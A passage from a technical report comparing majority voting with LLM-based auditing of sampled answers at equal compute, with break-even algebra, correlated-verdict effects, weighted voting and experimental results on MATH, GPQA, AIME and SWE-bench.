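Verdicts on the same output aren't independent, though, because a wrong answer that looks right once will probably look right again. Iyengar models this by giving each output its own probability q that any one audit accepts it. With many audits, the majority accepts nearly every output with q above one half and rejects nearly every output with q below it. If every q is 0 or 1, all audits of an output give the same verdict, so any compute spent on audits after the first is wasted.

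Repeated auditing can even lower the ceiling. Suppose 60% of wrong answers have a q of 0.75 and the rest have a q of 0.05. A single audit accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many audits accepts 60%, because it accepts all the answers with a q of 0.75. If the auditor accepts the same 90% of correct answers every time, repeated auditing doesn't change the acceptance rate for correct answers. At p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

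A rise in false accepts isn't enough to cause this, because the ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates. Keep the same wrong answers but give every correct answer a q of 0.6. Then the majority raises the true accept rate from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%. Writing T_k and F_k for the true and false accept rates of a majority of k audits, the ceiling falls below that of a single audit exactly when

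F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

which means that repetition multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

Iyengar tested the condition with the eight judges, drawing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised false accepts from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.052) and true accepts from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.026). The condition holds for these pooled rates, but the effect is tiny. When calculated for each problem separately, the ceiling fell on 61% of problems, and its average stayed at 0.72. Accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so eight extra audits per sample gave no meaningful improvement. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote among these judges is unlikely to reject them.

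On GPQA, nine audits per sample cut false accepts by a quarter and raised true accepts by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of problems. Accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 samples, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64. The gain grows with the number of samples because a higher ceiling helps more when the system is already close to it. But if an audit uses as much compute as a sample, 16 samples with nine audits each use 160 units of compute, compared with 32 for one audit each.

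Using average accept rates in the formula, Iyengar predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the actual gains. The judges' accuracy on GPQA varied with the difficulty of the question, which the averages don't reflect. Predictions that paired each problem's solve rate with the verdicts on that problem came within 0.2 points of the actual gains.

These calls went to a panel of different models, which probably overstates the benefit of repetition, since one model asked nine times should repeat its mistakes more often than eight models do. Kwok and colleagues did repeat a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and averaging sixteen readings raised its accuracy in picking the successful attempt from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces the noise in a score but not its bias, and they attribute the shrinking returns to errors that recur on the harder cases. They also split the question into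 three: whether the agent met every requirement, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. It may therefore be better to use extra audits to ask different questions than to repeat the same one.

### Stronger workers make more convincing mistakes

An auditor's false accept rate also depends on the worker, because some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. On HumanEval, Iyengar measured the share of each worker's wrong programs that passed the benchmark's original tests. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and 31% for GPT-4o. More able workers tended to have higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 workers on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten workers on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks.

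A likely reason is that a weak worker's faulty programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong worker's fail only in rare cases that a short list of tests leaves out. Stroebl and colleagues found such a program for a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. It converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Some of the rise could also come from the tasks, since the ones a strong worker still gets wrong may have the poorest tests.

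Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues and reuses their programs, but the two studies measured different quantities. Iyengar measured the false accept rate, which *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines as the share of all wrong answers that are accepted. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found that this share was higher for weaker workers.

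Both findings can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A weak worker that solves a task 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, has a ceiling of 88%. A strong worker that solves the task 85% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, has a ceiling of 95%. The strong worker's wrong programs pass far more often, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct.

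Stroebl and colleagues conclude from this that if a weak worker's ceiling is below the accuracy of a single sample from a strong worker, no number of audited samples will let the weak worker match the strong one. Several models they tested had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

For an auditor that returns a score, the problem seems to be mostly calibration. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. The larger model's answers tended to score higher whether they were right or wrong, so the same threshold was easier for them to pass. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each worker, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed the larger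 model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give.

This is one pair of workers from one family on one benchmark, and the strongest worker in the programming comparison was GPT-4o, so it is unclear how large either effect is for the frontier models of late 2026. If a scored auditor keeps its old threshold after the worker is upgraded, it could let through more wrong answers than before. Somebody has to grade a sample of the new worker's answers before resetting the threshold. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to reset.

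## The break-even point when a check costs as much as an attempt

A few lines of algebra give an exact comparison of auditing and voting with a budget of four calls. The calculation is original to this report. It assumes a task with two possible answers and independent samples, each correct with probability p. The auditor accepts correct samples at a fixed rate τ and wrong ones at a fixed rate f, and each audit is independent of the others. An audit uses as much compute as a sample, so λ = 1.

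### Two audited samples against four votes

As in the four-call example at the start of this report, the audited system draws two samples, audits each once, and picks one at random if both get the same verdict.

The system is right if both samples are correct, which has probability p², and wrong if neither is. The auditor matters only when exactly one sample is correct, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, the system submits the correct sample if the auditor accepts only that one, and half the time if both samples get the same verdict, so it is right with probability (1 + τ − f)/2.

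The difference τ − f is the auditor's *discrimination*, J. It is 0 for an auditor whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect one. The system's accuracy is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p) · (1 + J)/2 = p + p(1 − p)J.

Four votes are as accurate as three on a two-answer task, and the accuracy of three votes, in the same form, is

p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The two expressions differ only in the last factor, so the auditor wins exactly when

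J > 2p − 1.

| Solve rate p | J | Two audited samples | Four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 32.1% | 21.6% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 72.0% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 94.5% | 97.2% |

An auditor with J = 0.5 beats the vote whenever the worker's success rate p is below 75%. The comparison at p = 30% overstates the auditor's advantage, because voting does worse there than a single sample. When p is below one half, a single sample is the stronger baseline, and any auditor with J above 0 beats it.

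At this budget, false accepts and false rejects do equal damage because J = τ − f. With unlimited samples, only the ratio τ/f matters, so an auditor can do well by one standard and poorly by the other. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. On one class of tasks, the programs by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the benchmark's attack submissions, but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. If they also rejected every other wrong solution, and each check used as much compute as a sample, their precision ceiling would be 100% but their J would be only 0.23. With four calls, they would then lose to the vote at any solve rate above 61.5%.

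### Judging more often right than the worker

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores auditors by balanced accuracy, the average of the true accept rate and the share of wrong answers that the auditor rejects. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it exceeds p exactly when J > 2p − 1. An auditor that uses as much compute as a sample therefore needs a balanced accuracy higher than the worker's solve rate, p.

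Published balanced accuracies suggest a break-even solve rate somewhere between 69% and 88%. On mathematical proofs, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies of 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B and 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest and highest of the models tested. In *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026), GPT-6 Astra accepted 89.0% of the true items and rejected 61.0% of the false ones, a balanced accuracy of 75.0%, or 69.4% as an average over the benchmark's ten tasks. The range is only a rough guide, because a system can't put proofs to a vote and most tasks have more than two possible answers.

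The language-model judges that Iyengar examined on MATH-500 had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, while the worker, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, got about 78% of its samples right. On these averages, voting would do better than the judges.

When a worker gets most steps right, an auditor with a verification rate only slightly above the worker's solve rate falls far short of break-even. An auditor that accepts every step agrees with human annotators on all the correct ones, so its verification rate equals the worker's solve rate even though its J is 0. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and each agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. That result alone does not show that any of the three would reach break-even as an auditor.

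### More expensive audits

If an audit costs as much as two samples, two audited samples use six units of compute. The alternative is six votes, which are as accurate as five. The required J becomes

(2p − 1)(1 + 3p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.6 the break-even point is 0.344, up from 0.2 at λ = 1. At p = 0.9 it is above 1, so even a perfect auditor gives lower accuracy than more worker samples (99.0% against 99.1%). Such a λ is ordinary, because an auditor that is the same size as the worker and writes as much has a λ of about 2 when the compute for reading the sample is included.

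The system can avoid this increase by auditing only one sample. If the auditor accepts it, the system submits it, and otherwise it submits the other sample unaudited. With s as the probability that the auditor accepts a sample, the accuracy is

τp + (1 − s)p = p + p(1 − p)J,

exactly the same as with two audits. The second audit adds nothing, just as the fourth vote adds nothing.

Two samples and one audit use three units of compute at λ = 1 and four at λ = 2. Three votes and four votes are equally accurate, so the required J is 2p − 1 in both cases. At λ = 2 and p = 0.6, an auditor with J = 0.3 gives an accuracy of 67.2%. If the system audits one sample, it uses as much compute as four votes, which are 64.8% accurate. If it audits both, it uses as much as six votes, which are more accurate than the auditor at 68.3%.

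Just below λ = 1, the same design uses slightly less compute than three votes. If every task gets the same budget, that compute is enough for only two votes, which are no better than one, so the design beats voting at any J above 0.

### An auditor that solves the task again

On a two-answer task, the re-solving auditor described earlier accepts a correct sample with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Its J is therefore 2p − 1, the break-even value, so it ties with voting at every solve rate, not only at 60%.

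An auditor that uses as much compute as a worker sample is worth running only if its verdict provides information that another sample would not. *Odds Law* proves the related result that no number of verdicts based on the same evidence can give a more reliable decision than the best decision made directly from that evidence.

The same paper gives an example that strongly favours auditing. The worker is right 55% of the time, and each audit accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. J is therefore 0.6, and the break-even value is 0.1. An answer that passes five such audits is right 99.9% of the time. The paper estimates that finding one takes a few dozen calls, compared with about 1,400 votes for the same reliability. The voting figure comes from a loose bound, and about 950 votes would be enough, but auditing still takes far fewer calls. This advantage depends on the five verdicts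 being independent given whether the answer is correct, and verdicts from repeated audits of one solution usually aren't.

Many auditors solve the task again. Zhou and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o as auditors and found that they tended to write their own reference solution and compare the sample with it. On hard problems, the reference solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections. An auditor that works this way can do little better than another attempt.

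An auditor can check some answers without solving the problem, for example by looking for repeated digits in a completed Sudoku. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that auditing helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. They argue that verifying an answer to these questions takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it.

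The auditor's method matters as well as the task. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), auditors spent about 128,000 tokens on each Putnam100 solution, with false rejects limited to 5%. Repeated judgments of the whole solution caught 41.4% of the wrong solutions. A structured audit, which breaks a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and then tests each proposal, caught 86.2%. With the same number of tokens, the structured audit raises J from 0.36 to 0.81 and the break-even solve rate under the two-answer formula from 68% to 91%. But audits this long may use much more compute than the solutions did, so λ could be well above 1.

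### When wrong answers differ

With more than two possible answers, voting can become more accurate, but the audited system's accuracy stays at p + p(1 − p)J because it never uses agreement between samples.

If wrong answers never coincide, four votes fail when all four samples are wrong, and three times in four when exactly one is correct. They succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 3p(1 − p)³.

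The required J is then p(3 − 2p), which reaches 1 at p = 0.5. Above that solve rate, a vote over four samples beats two samples with perfect audits. At p = 0.6, the vote is right 85.9% of the time. The audited system is right 84% of the time, because both of its samples are wrong in the other 16% of cases.

Most tasks probably lie between these extremes. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on MATH-500, Althoubi found that two wrong samples of the same problem agreed about half the time. A task with two equally likely wrong answers has the same rate of agreement, and its required J is 3.5p − 1.5p² − 1.

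| Solve rate p | One possible wrong answer | Two equally likely wrong answers | Wrong answers never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | above 0 | above 0 | 0.72 |
| 50% | above 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.56 | impossible |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.78 | impossible |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.94 | impossible |

An auditor with J = 0.5 beats four votes at solve rates up to 75% when there is only one possible wrong answer, up to 57% when there are two, and up to 19% when wrong answers never coincide. So how often the worker repeats a wrong answer can matter as much as the auditor's quality.

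The re-solving auditor no longer ties with the vote when wrong answers differ, and at p = 0.6 it falls 11.5 points behind. About two thirds of that gap comes from cases where both samples are wrong but at least one of the answers the auditor produced and discarded is right.

If the auditor reports its own answer and that answer counts as a vote, the same four calls recover the full 85.9%. Reporting the answer takes almost no extra compute when the auditor already writes out a reference solution.

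### Mixed tasks and unlimited budgets

Neither audits nor votes change accuracy on tasks the worker always or never solves. If J is the same on every task, the break-even J across a set of two-answer tasks is the average of 2p − 1, with each task weighted by p(1 − p).

Average accuracy can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a worker always solves two thirds of the tasks and solves the others 30% of the time. The tasks it always solves have no weight, and on the rest any J above 0 beats a single sample. But its average accuracy is 77%, and using that figure in the formula gives a required J of 0.53. The MATH-500 judges might therefore be more useful than their averages indicate, depending on how well they judge the problems the worker solves only sometimes.

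With an unlimited budget, J no longer determines which method is more accurate on a single two-answer task. If p is above one half, voting accuracy approaches 100%, while an auditor that sometimes accepts wrong answers has a maximum precision below that. Voting accuracy approaches zero when p is below one half, so any auditor that accepts some correct answers does better.

On a mixture of easier and harder tasks, the system needs to do reasonably well on both. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 80% and half have a solve rate of 30%, and the auditor accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With four calls, auditing answers 64% of tasks correctly and voting 56%. As the budget grows, voting falls towards 50%, because it gets nearly all of the easier tasks right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong. Auditing approaches 91% on the easier half and 53% on the harder half,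 or about 72% overall.

The 72% limit applies to choosing at random among accepted samples, and taking a vote among them does better with the same auditor. On the harder tasks, 24% of all samples are correct and accepted, while 21% are wrong and accepted. The right answer is therefore the most common one among accepted samples, and the vote's accuracy approaches 100% on both halves.

The lead is so narrow that reaching 95% reliability on the harder tasks takes about 2,700 calls. The rule also depends on the auditor judging each wrong sample independently, but on a two-answer task all the wrong samples give the same answer. An auditor that finds this answer convincing may accept it almost every time, and the wrong answer would then win this vote too.

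### Assumptions that real systems break

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Condorcet's jury theorem: voters are independent, equally competent and better than chance, and each chooses between two options. The formula for two audited samples needs weaker assumptions and holds even when the auditor's two verdicts are correlated, because only the average accept rates affect how often the system picks the correct sample. But those rates must be measured on cases where one sample is right and the other wrong, and they may differ from rates measured over a whole benchmark.

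J also changes with the worker. In the mathematics experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its J could therefore be at most 0.68 for the weaker worker and 0.17 for the stronger one, if it accepted every correct solution. With these maximum values, the break-even solve rate would fall from 84% to 58.5%. A stronger worker can thus weaken the case for an auditor by both raising the required J and lowering the actual J.

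An auditor's value also depends on how hard the problems are. On mathematics problems that the tested models solved 10% to 30% of the time, auditors reached a balanced accuracy of at most about 65%, or a J of 0.3, which is enough to improve on a single sample. On natural-language reasoning problems of the same difficulty, their balanced accuracy was below 50%, so J was negative and following their verdicts would be worse than submitting a single sample.

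Samples may also fail together, for example because they all rely on the same misleading document. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, models workers that are normally wrong 20% of the time, but 80% of the time when such a shared failure occurs. A majority vote of nine workers is wrong in 1.96% of cases if there are no shared failures, and in 11.57% of all cases if one in ten has a shared failure.

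The same error rates also change the break-even J for four calls, which is 0.60 without shared failures. With them, it falls to 0.48 if the auditor judges as well as usual during a shared failure, and to 0.53 if it can only guess. If the same evidence misleads the auditor every time, the J it needs in ordinary cases rises to 0.64. Shared errors among the samples therefore favour an auditor only if it mostly avoids them. That may be a reason to use a different model as the auditor, since *TCS-BENCH* (2026) found that frontier models judged their own proofs poorly but judged another model's proofs well.

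## Voting and auditing measured at equal compute

The break-even formulas assume independent samples and an auditor with known accept rates. Experiments can avoid both assumptions by giving voting and auditing the same compute on real problems and counting correct answers.

Singhi and colleagues compared voting and auditing most directly, using one model both to solve the problems and to audit the solutions. Voting was more accurate at small and medium compute budgets, and auditing was more accurate only at very large ones. Later experiments suggest that auditing did worse partly because of how the system used the auditor's verdicts.

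### One model as worker and auditor

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B generated up to 256 samples for each of 128 MATH problems and audited each sample up to 32 times. Each audit ends with a yes or a no. The system averages the probability that the model gives to "Yes" over all audits of a sample, then submits the sample with the highest average.

Singhi and colleagues trained this auditor specifically to check solutions. They had Llama write four solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, then gave GPT-4o the reference solutions and had it write checks of Llama's solutions. They discarded the checks that reached the wrong verdict, kept equal numbers of yes and no verdicts, and fine-tuned Llama to write similar checks.

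With 32 audits per sample, the auditor matched voting with a quarter of the samples. But at λ = 2, a sample with 32 audits uses as much compute as 65 plain samples, so the auditor used about 16 times as much compute as voting. Across all the combinations of samples and audits in the experiment, auditing needed at least 8 times the compute of voting to match it, and 128 times to beat the best voting result by 3.8%.

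The other models and benchmarks gave the same pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and QwQ-32B audited with only a prompt.

| Worker and auditor | Auditor | Problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | trained | AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double at 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | trained | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
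| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted | GPQA | not stated | 2.5% at 256 times |
| QwQ-32B | prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition.

In the main experiment, voting leveled off at about 128 samples, and more votes added almost nothing. So when auditing produces a gain at 128 times the compute, that compute would not have been better spent on more votes. If auditing needed 8 times the compute of the 128-sample vote to match it, the two methods perform equally well at a budget of about 1,000 samples per problem. Auditing is the better choice only above that budget.

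The 3.8% gain also seems to come from the largest audited system tested, so a larger one might have gained more. That system takes 256 samples and audits each one 32 times, which uses 16,640 units of compute, 130 times as much as 128 plain samples.

But nobody ran a vote of that size. Singhi and colleagues drew at most 256 samples and assumed that voting accuracy stays flat once it levels off, which is reasonable but not exact. Brown and colleagues saw accuracy on MATH improve by about one point between 100 and 10,000 samples. An improvement of that size would leave most of the 3.8% intact but could account for much of the 1.7% that the 70-billion-parameter model gained. Accuracy can also fall on hard questions, as it did very slightly for one of Bahuguna's models.

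The test sets are also small. If the gains are in percentage points, 3.8% of 128 MATH problems is about five problems and 1.7% is about two. The 2.5% gain on the 64-question GPQA test is less than two questions, and QwQ-32B's gain on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 is less than one problem. Gains can be fractions of a problem because the figures average over many ways of drawing the samples, but this averaging doesn't make up for having so few problems. The consistent pattern across six tests is better evidence than any single gain.

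### Hard problems and trained auditors

Auditing helped most on hard problems. Singhi and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, using the trained Llama auditor with 32 audits per sample. On the hardest level, auditing was up to 30% more accurate than voting in relative terms. If voting solved 30% of the problems, for example, a gain of that size would mean auditing solved 39%.

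The break-even formula predicts this, since an auditor can be less accurate and still break even when the worker is usually wrong. Auditors also judge hard problems less accurately, as Bae and Zhou and colleagues found, but in this experiment difficulty evidently hurt voting more.

The auditor didn't need training on problems as hard as the ones it judged. On AIME 2024, Llama-3.1-8B with an auditor trained only on MATH solved almost twice as many problems as it did with voting. A model of this size solves few AIME problems, so almost doubling the number may mean only a handful more, which is a small gain for 256 times the compute.

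On MATH, the trained Llama-3.1-8B auditor needed up to 16 times less compute than the untrained version to reach the same accuracy, even though its audits could be twice as long. This doesn't count the compute used for the training and for GPT-4o's checks, both of which are done only once.

Some of that difference could come from a poor prompt for the untrained auditor. The paper's appendix prints the problem-solving prompt in place of the auditor's, presumably by mistake, so readers can't tell how well the auditor was instructed. QwQ-32B received detailed instructions to check each step and calculation, locate every error and explain it.

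In most cases, the auditors needed at least 32 audits per sample to do well. Singhi and colleagues suggest that individual verdicts are noisy and that better auditors would need fewer of them. Reducing the number of audits from 32 to two would cut the compute per sample from 65 units to 5.

### Dividing a budget between samples and audits

A system that audits has to choose how many samples to draw and how many times to audit each. If it draws too few samples, they may all be wrong, and if it runs too few audits, it may not recognize a correct answer when there is one.

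Singhi and colleagues measured the best division for trained Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, using up to 128 samples and 128 audits of each. For every budget C, they found the number of samples S and the number of audits per sample V that gave the highest accuracy, and fitted a power law to each:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the budget, the system should draw about 3.7 times as many samples and audit each about 2.5 times as often. The total number of audits then grows roughly tenfold, in line with the budget, because most of the compute goes to audits.

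Qwen-2.5-7B had exponents of 0.75 for samples and 0.32 for audits per sample, and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.69 and 0.43. Singhi and colleagues conclude that the number of samples should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of audits per sample, although the ratio of Qwen's exponents is about 2.3. The exponent for samples is larger in all three models, but the exact values differ.

Audits can still take most of the compute. At λ = 2, a system that audits each sample eight times spends 94% of its compute on audits, and this share grows with the budget because the number of audits per sample also grows.

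The fit also covers only systems that audit. At the smaller budgets in these experiments, the best number of audits was zero.

### Adding scores to the vote

Singhi and colleagues always submitted the sample with the highest score. This method ignores how many samples agree on an answer, which is the information that makes voting effective. *Weighted voting* uses both the scores and the number of samples that agree.

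The system first draws several samples and has an auditor score each one. It then groups the samples by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and submits the answer with the highest total. Suppose six samples give three different answers:

| Answer | Scores of its samples | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.90, 0.80 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

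A plain vote submits 12 and best-of-N submits 7, but weighted voting submits 15, which has both high scores and some agreement.

With many samples, each answer's total score is proportional to its share of the samples times its average score. If the right answer has a share of 30% and the most common wrong answer has 40%, the right answer beats it when its average score is more than a third higher. If the scores are unrelated to the answers, all the averages are about equal and the result is the same as a plain vote. A poor auditor therefore does little damage, as long as it isn't biased towards a wrong answer. It can do more damage in best-of-N, where a single wrong sample with a very high score is enough to make the final answer wrong.

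Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested weighted voting with a small auditor. The worker was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The auditor had 1.5 billion parameters and output one score per sample. They trained it on mathematics solutions from ten models to score correct solutions above wrong ones.

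They also tried *pessimistic verification*, which submits the answer with the highest value of

average score − α · ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of samples, n is the number that gave this answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger for answers with little support. With α = 0.5, the value they used, this rule also submits 15 in the example.

With 32 samples per problem, the accuracies were:

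| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Scoring all 32 samples used about 2% as much compute as drawing them, less than drawing one more sample would use, so the methods are compared at nearly equal compute. The two combined methods beat the plain vote on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Across different numbers of samples, the largest gain on AIME 2025 was 5.1%. The gain on GPQA is encouraging because the auditor had trained only on mathematics.

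The AIME 2025 column also shows how much the selection rule matters. With the same samples and scores, best-of-N was 5.8 points worse than the plain vote, and weighted voting was 2.2 points better than it. Singhi and colleagues used best-of-N throughout, so their auditors might have matched voting with less compute if the system had also counted votes.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) helps explain why combining voting with a scorer works. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting picked a correct answer 99.7% of the time when most samples were correct, compared with 92.7% for a trained scorer. The scorer did better on problems where correct samples were in the minority, and was slightly ahead over both groups, 76.5% to 75.4%. Weighted voting can use each signal where it is stronger. These figures are for equal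 numbers of samples and don't count the compute used for scoring.

The auditor adds little compute in the AIME tests because it is small, the worker writes at length, and the auditor reads only the final write-up, not the worker's long reasoning. Fadeeva and colleagues instead used an auditor much larger than the worker. Weighting 25 votes by the auditor's scores raised average accuracy by 3.2 points, to 59.4%, but took more than five times the compute of a plain vote over the same samples. A plain vote could use about 140 samples for that much compute, so the comparison at 25 samples doesn't show that the scores were worth the extra compute.

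### When an expensive auditor overtakes a cheap one

Montgomery and colleagues also tested Heimdall, a compute-intensive auditor that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its developers trained it from the same 32-billion-parameter model that served as the worker. Drawing 32 samples used 2.0 × 10^16 operations, and auditing each of them once used 3.1 × 10^16. This gives a λ of about 1.55, so a Heimdall audit takes more compute than another sample. The system used pessimistic verification to combine Heimdall's verdicts with the vote.

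With one Heimdall audit per sample, the system performed worse than the low-compute auditor at every size up to 128 samples. With two audits per sample, it overtook the low-compute auditor at about 2.2 × 10^16 operations. That budget covers about 35 unaudited samples, or eight or nine samples with two Heimdall audits each.

The lower-compute auditor was already ahead of the plain vote, so Heimdall had also overtaken the plain vote by this budget. This budget is far below the roughly 1,000 samples at which the trained Llama auditor drew level with voting. An auditor that uses more compute than a sample can therefore be worth using at a budget that could be practical for some systems.

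The difference could have several causes. Heimdall is a larger model with more specialized training, the system combined its verdicts with the vote, and the problems were harder for the worker. The experiments don't separate these possible causes. The estimate of 35 samples comes from 30 competition problems.

At smaller budgets, Heimdall was clearly worse than the auditor that needs less compute. It trailed by 6.1% with compute for about eight samples and by 2.5% for about 16. Heimdall uses so much of these budgets that the worker can produce only a few samples, and often none of them is correct.

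The paper's headline figure, an advantage of up to 15.3% for the low-compute auditor, comes from a comparison at equal waiting time on a single graphics processor, with a limit of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, one sample and two Heimdall audits take almost exactly that long. Heimdall therefore apparently had only one sample and nothing to choose between, while the low-compute auditor had about 16. The advantage shrank to 2.8% at 15.7 minutes, which is enough for four samples with two Heimdall audits each, and Heimdall took the lead at 22.5 minutes.

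### One audit per sample or nine

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar asks how many judge calls each answer should get when a judge call takes as much compute as generating an answer. Iyengar reused the Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers and the eight judges described earlier. Budgets ranged from 16 to 1,024 units per problem, and the system could use one, three, five or nine judge calls per answer. It submitted a random answer from those the judges accepted.

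Iyengar compared fixed rules with a planner called SPLIT, which starts with a pilot on problems with known answers. The pilot measures how often the worker solves each problem and how often the judges accept its right and wrong answers. SPLIT uses these rates to predict the accuracy of each possible division of the budget, then picks the division with the highest predicted accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost on average on new problems, compared with the best division in hindsight.

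| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Growth by the Llama-3.1-8B exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

These losses fit the earlier finding that extra judge calls change little on MATH-500 but remove wrong answers on GPQA, where stopping at one call loses 2.58 points. Always making nine calls is even worse, probably because the budgets are small. With 16 units, a system can generate and check only one answer at nine calls each, compared with eight answers at one call each. With 1,024 units, it can still check about 100 answers at nine calls each, and the extra checking is more useful.

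The paper calls the rule with one judge call "generation only", which is misleading because this system still spends half of its budget on audits. The test includes no plain vote, so its results show how much to audit in a system that already audits, but not whether auditing beats voting.

The exponents from Singhi and colleagues did well here, even though they were fitted to a different model and a different kind of auditor. In another of Iyengar's tests, on MATH with a simulated auditor, the same rule lost almost 12 points. Iyengar's version of the rule always uses the strongest available worker, a 70-billion-parameter model. At the smallest budgets, the system couldn't draw even one sample from it and submitted nothing, while SPLIT drew three samples from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. The loss comes from the choice of worker, so it is weak evidence about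 the exponents.

A test on software issues from SWE-bench Verified shows that how strict the auditor should be also depends on the budget. An agent with 32 billion parameters wrote patches, and a language model acting as the auditor estimated the probability that each was correct. With a single attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of issues. Rejecting patches with an estimate below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the auditor rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT therefore used no auditor for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Its average loss was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for submitting a random patch.

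Submitting the patch with the highest estimate was better than any fixed threshold once there were two or more attempts. With 16 attempts, it led by 4.4 points. Fixed thresholds did worse partly because they submit nothing when they reject every patch.

A system can also reallocate its budget while it runs. On CodeContests, with public tests as the auditor, Iyengar simulated a system that stops working on a problem once a program passes them. This saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points. The result was about as good as the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

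SPLIT works well partly because it only needs to rank the options. If it overestimates every option by the same amount, it still picks the right one. But it needs a pilot that resembles the real work, typically with 32 samples for each problem and a known answer to grade them against. The reported budgets don't include the compute for the pilot, and a new worker requires a new pilot.

### Better audits and newer models

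Most of these experiments get a more reliable verdict by asking the same question repeatedly. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* suggests that this uses an auditor's compute inefficiently. Its structured audit, which proposes specific errors and then tests each one, caught at least as many wrong proofs as repeated judgments did at every token budget shown.

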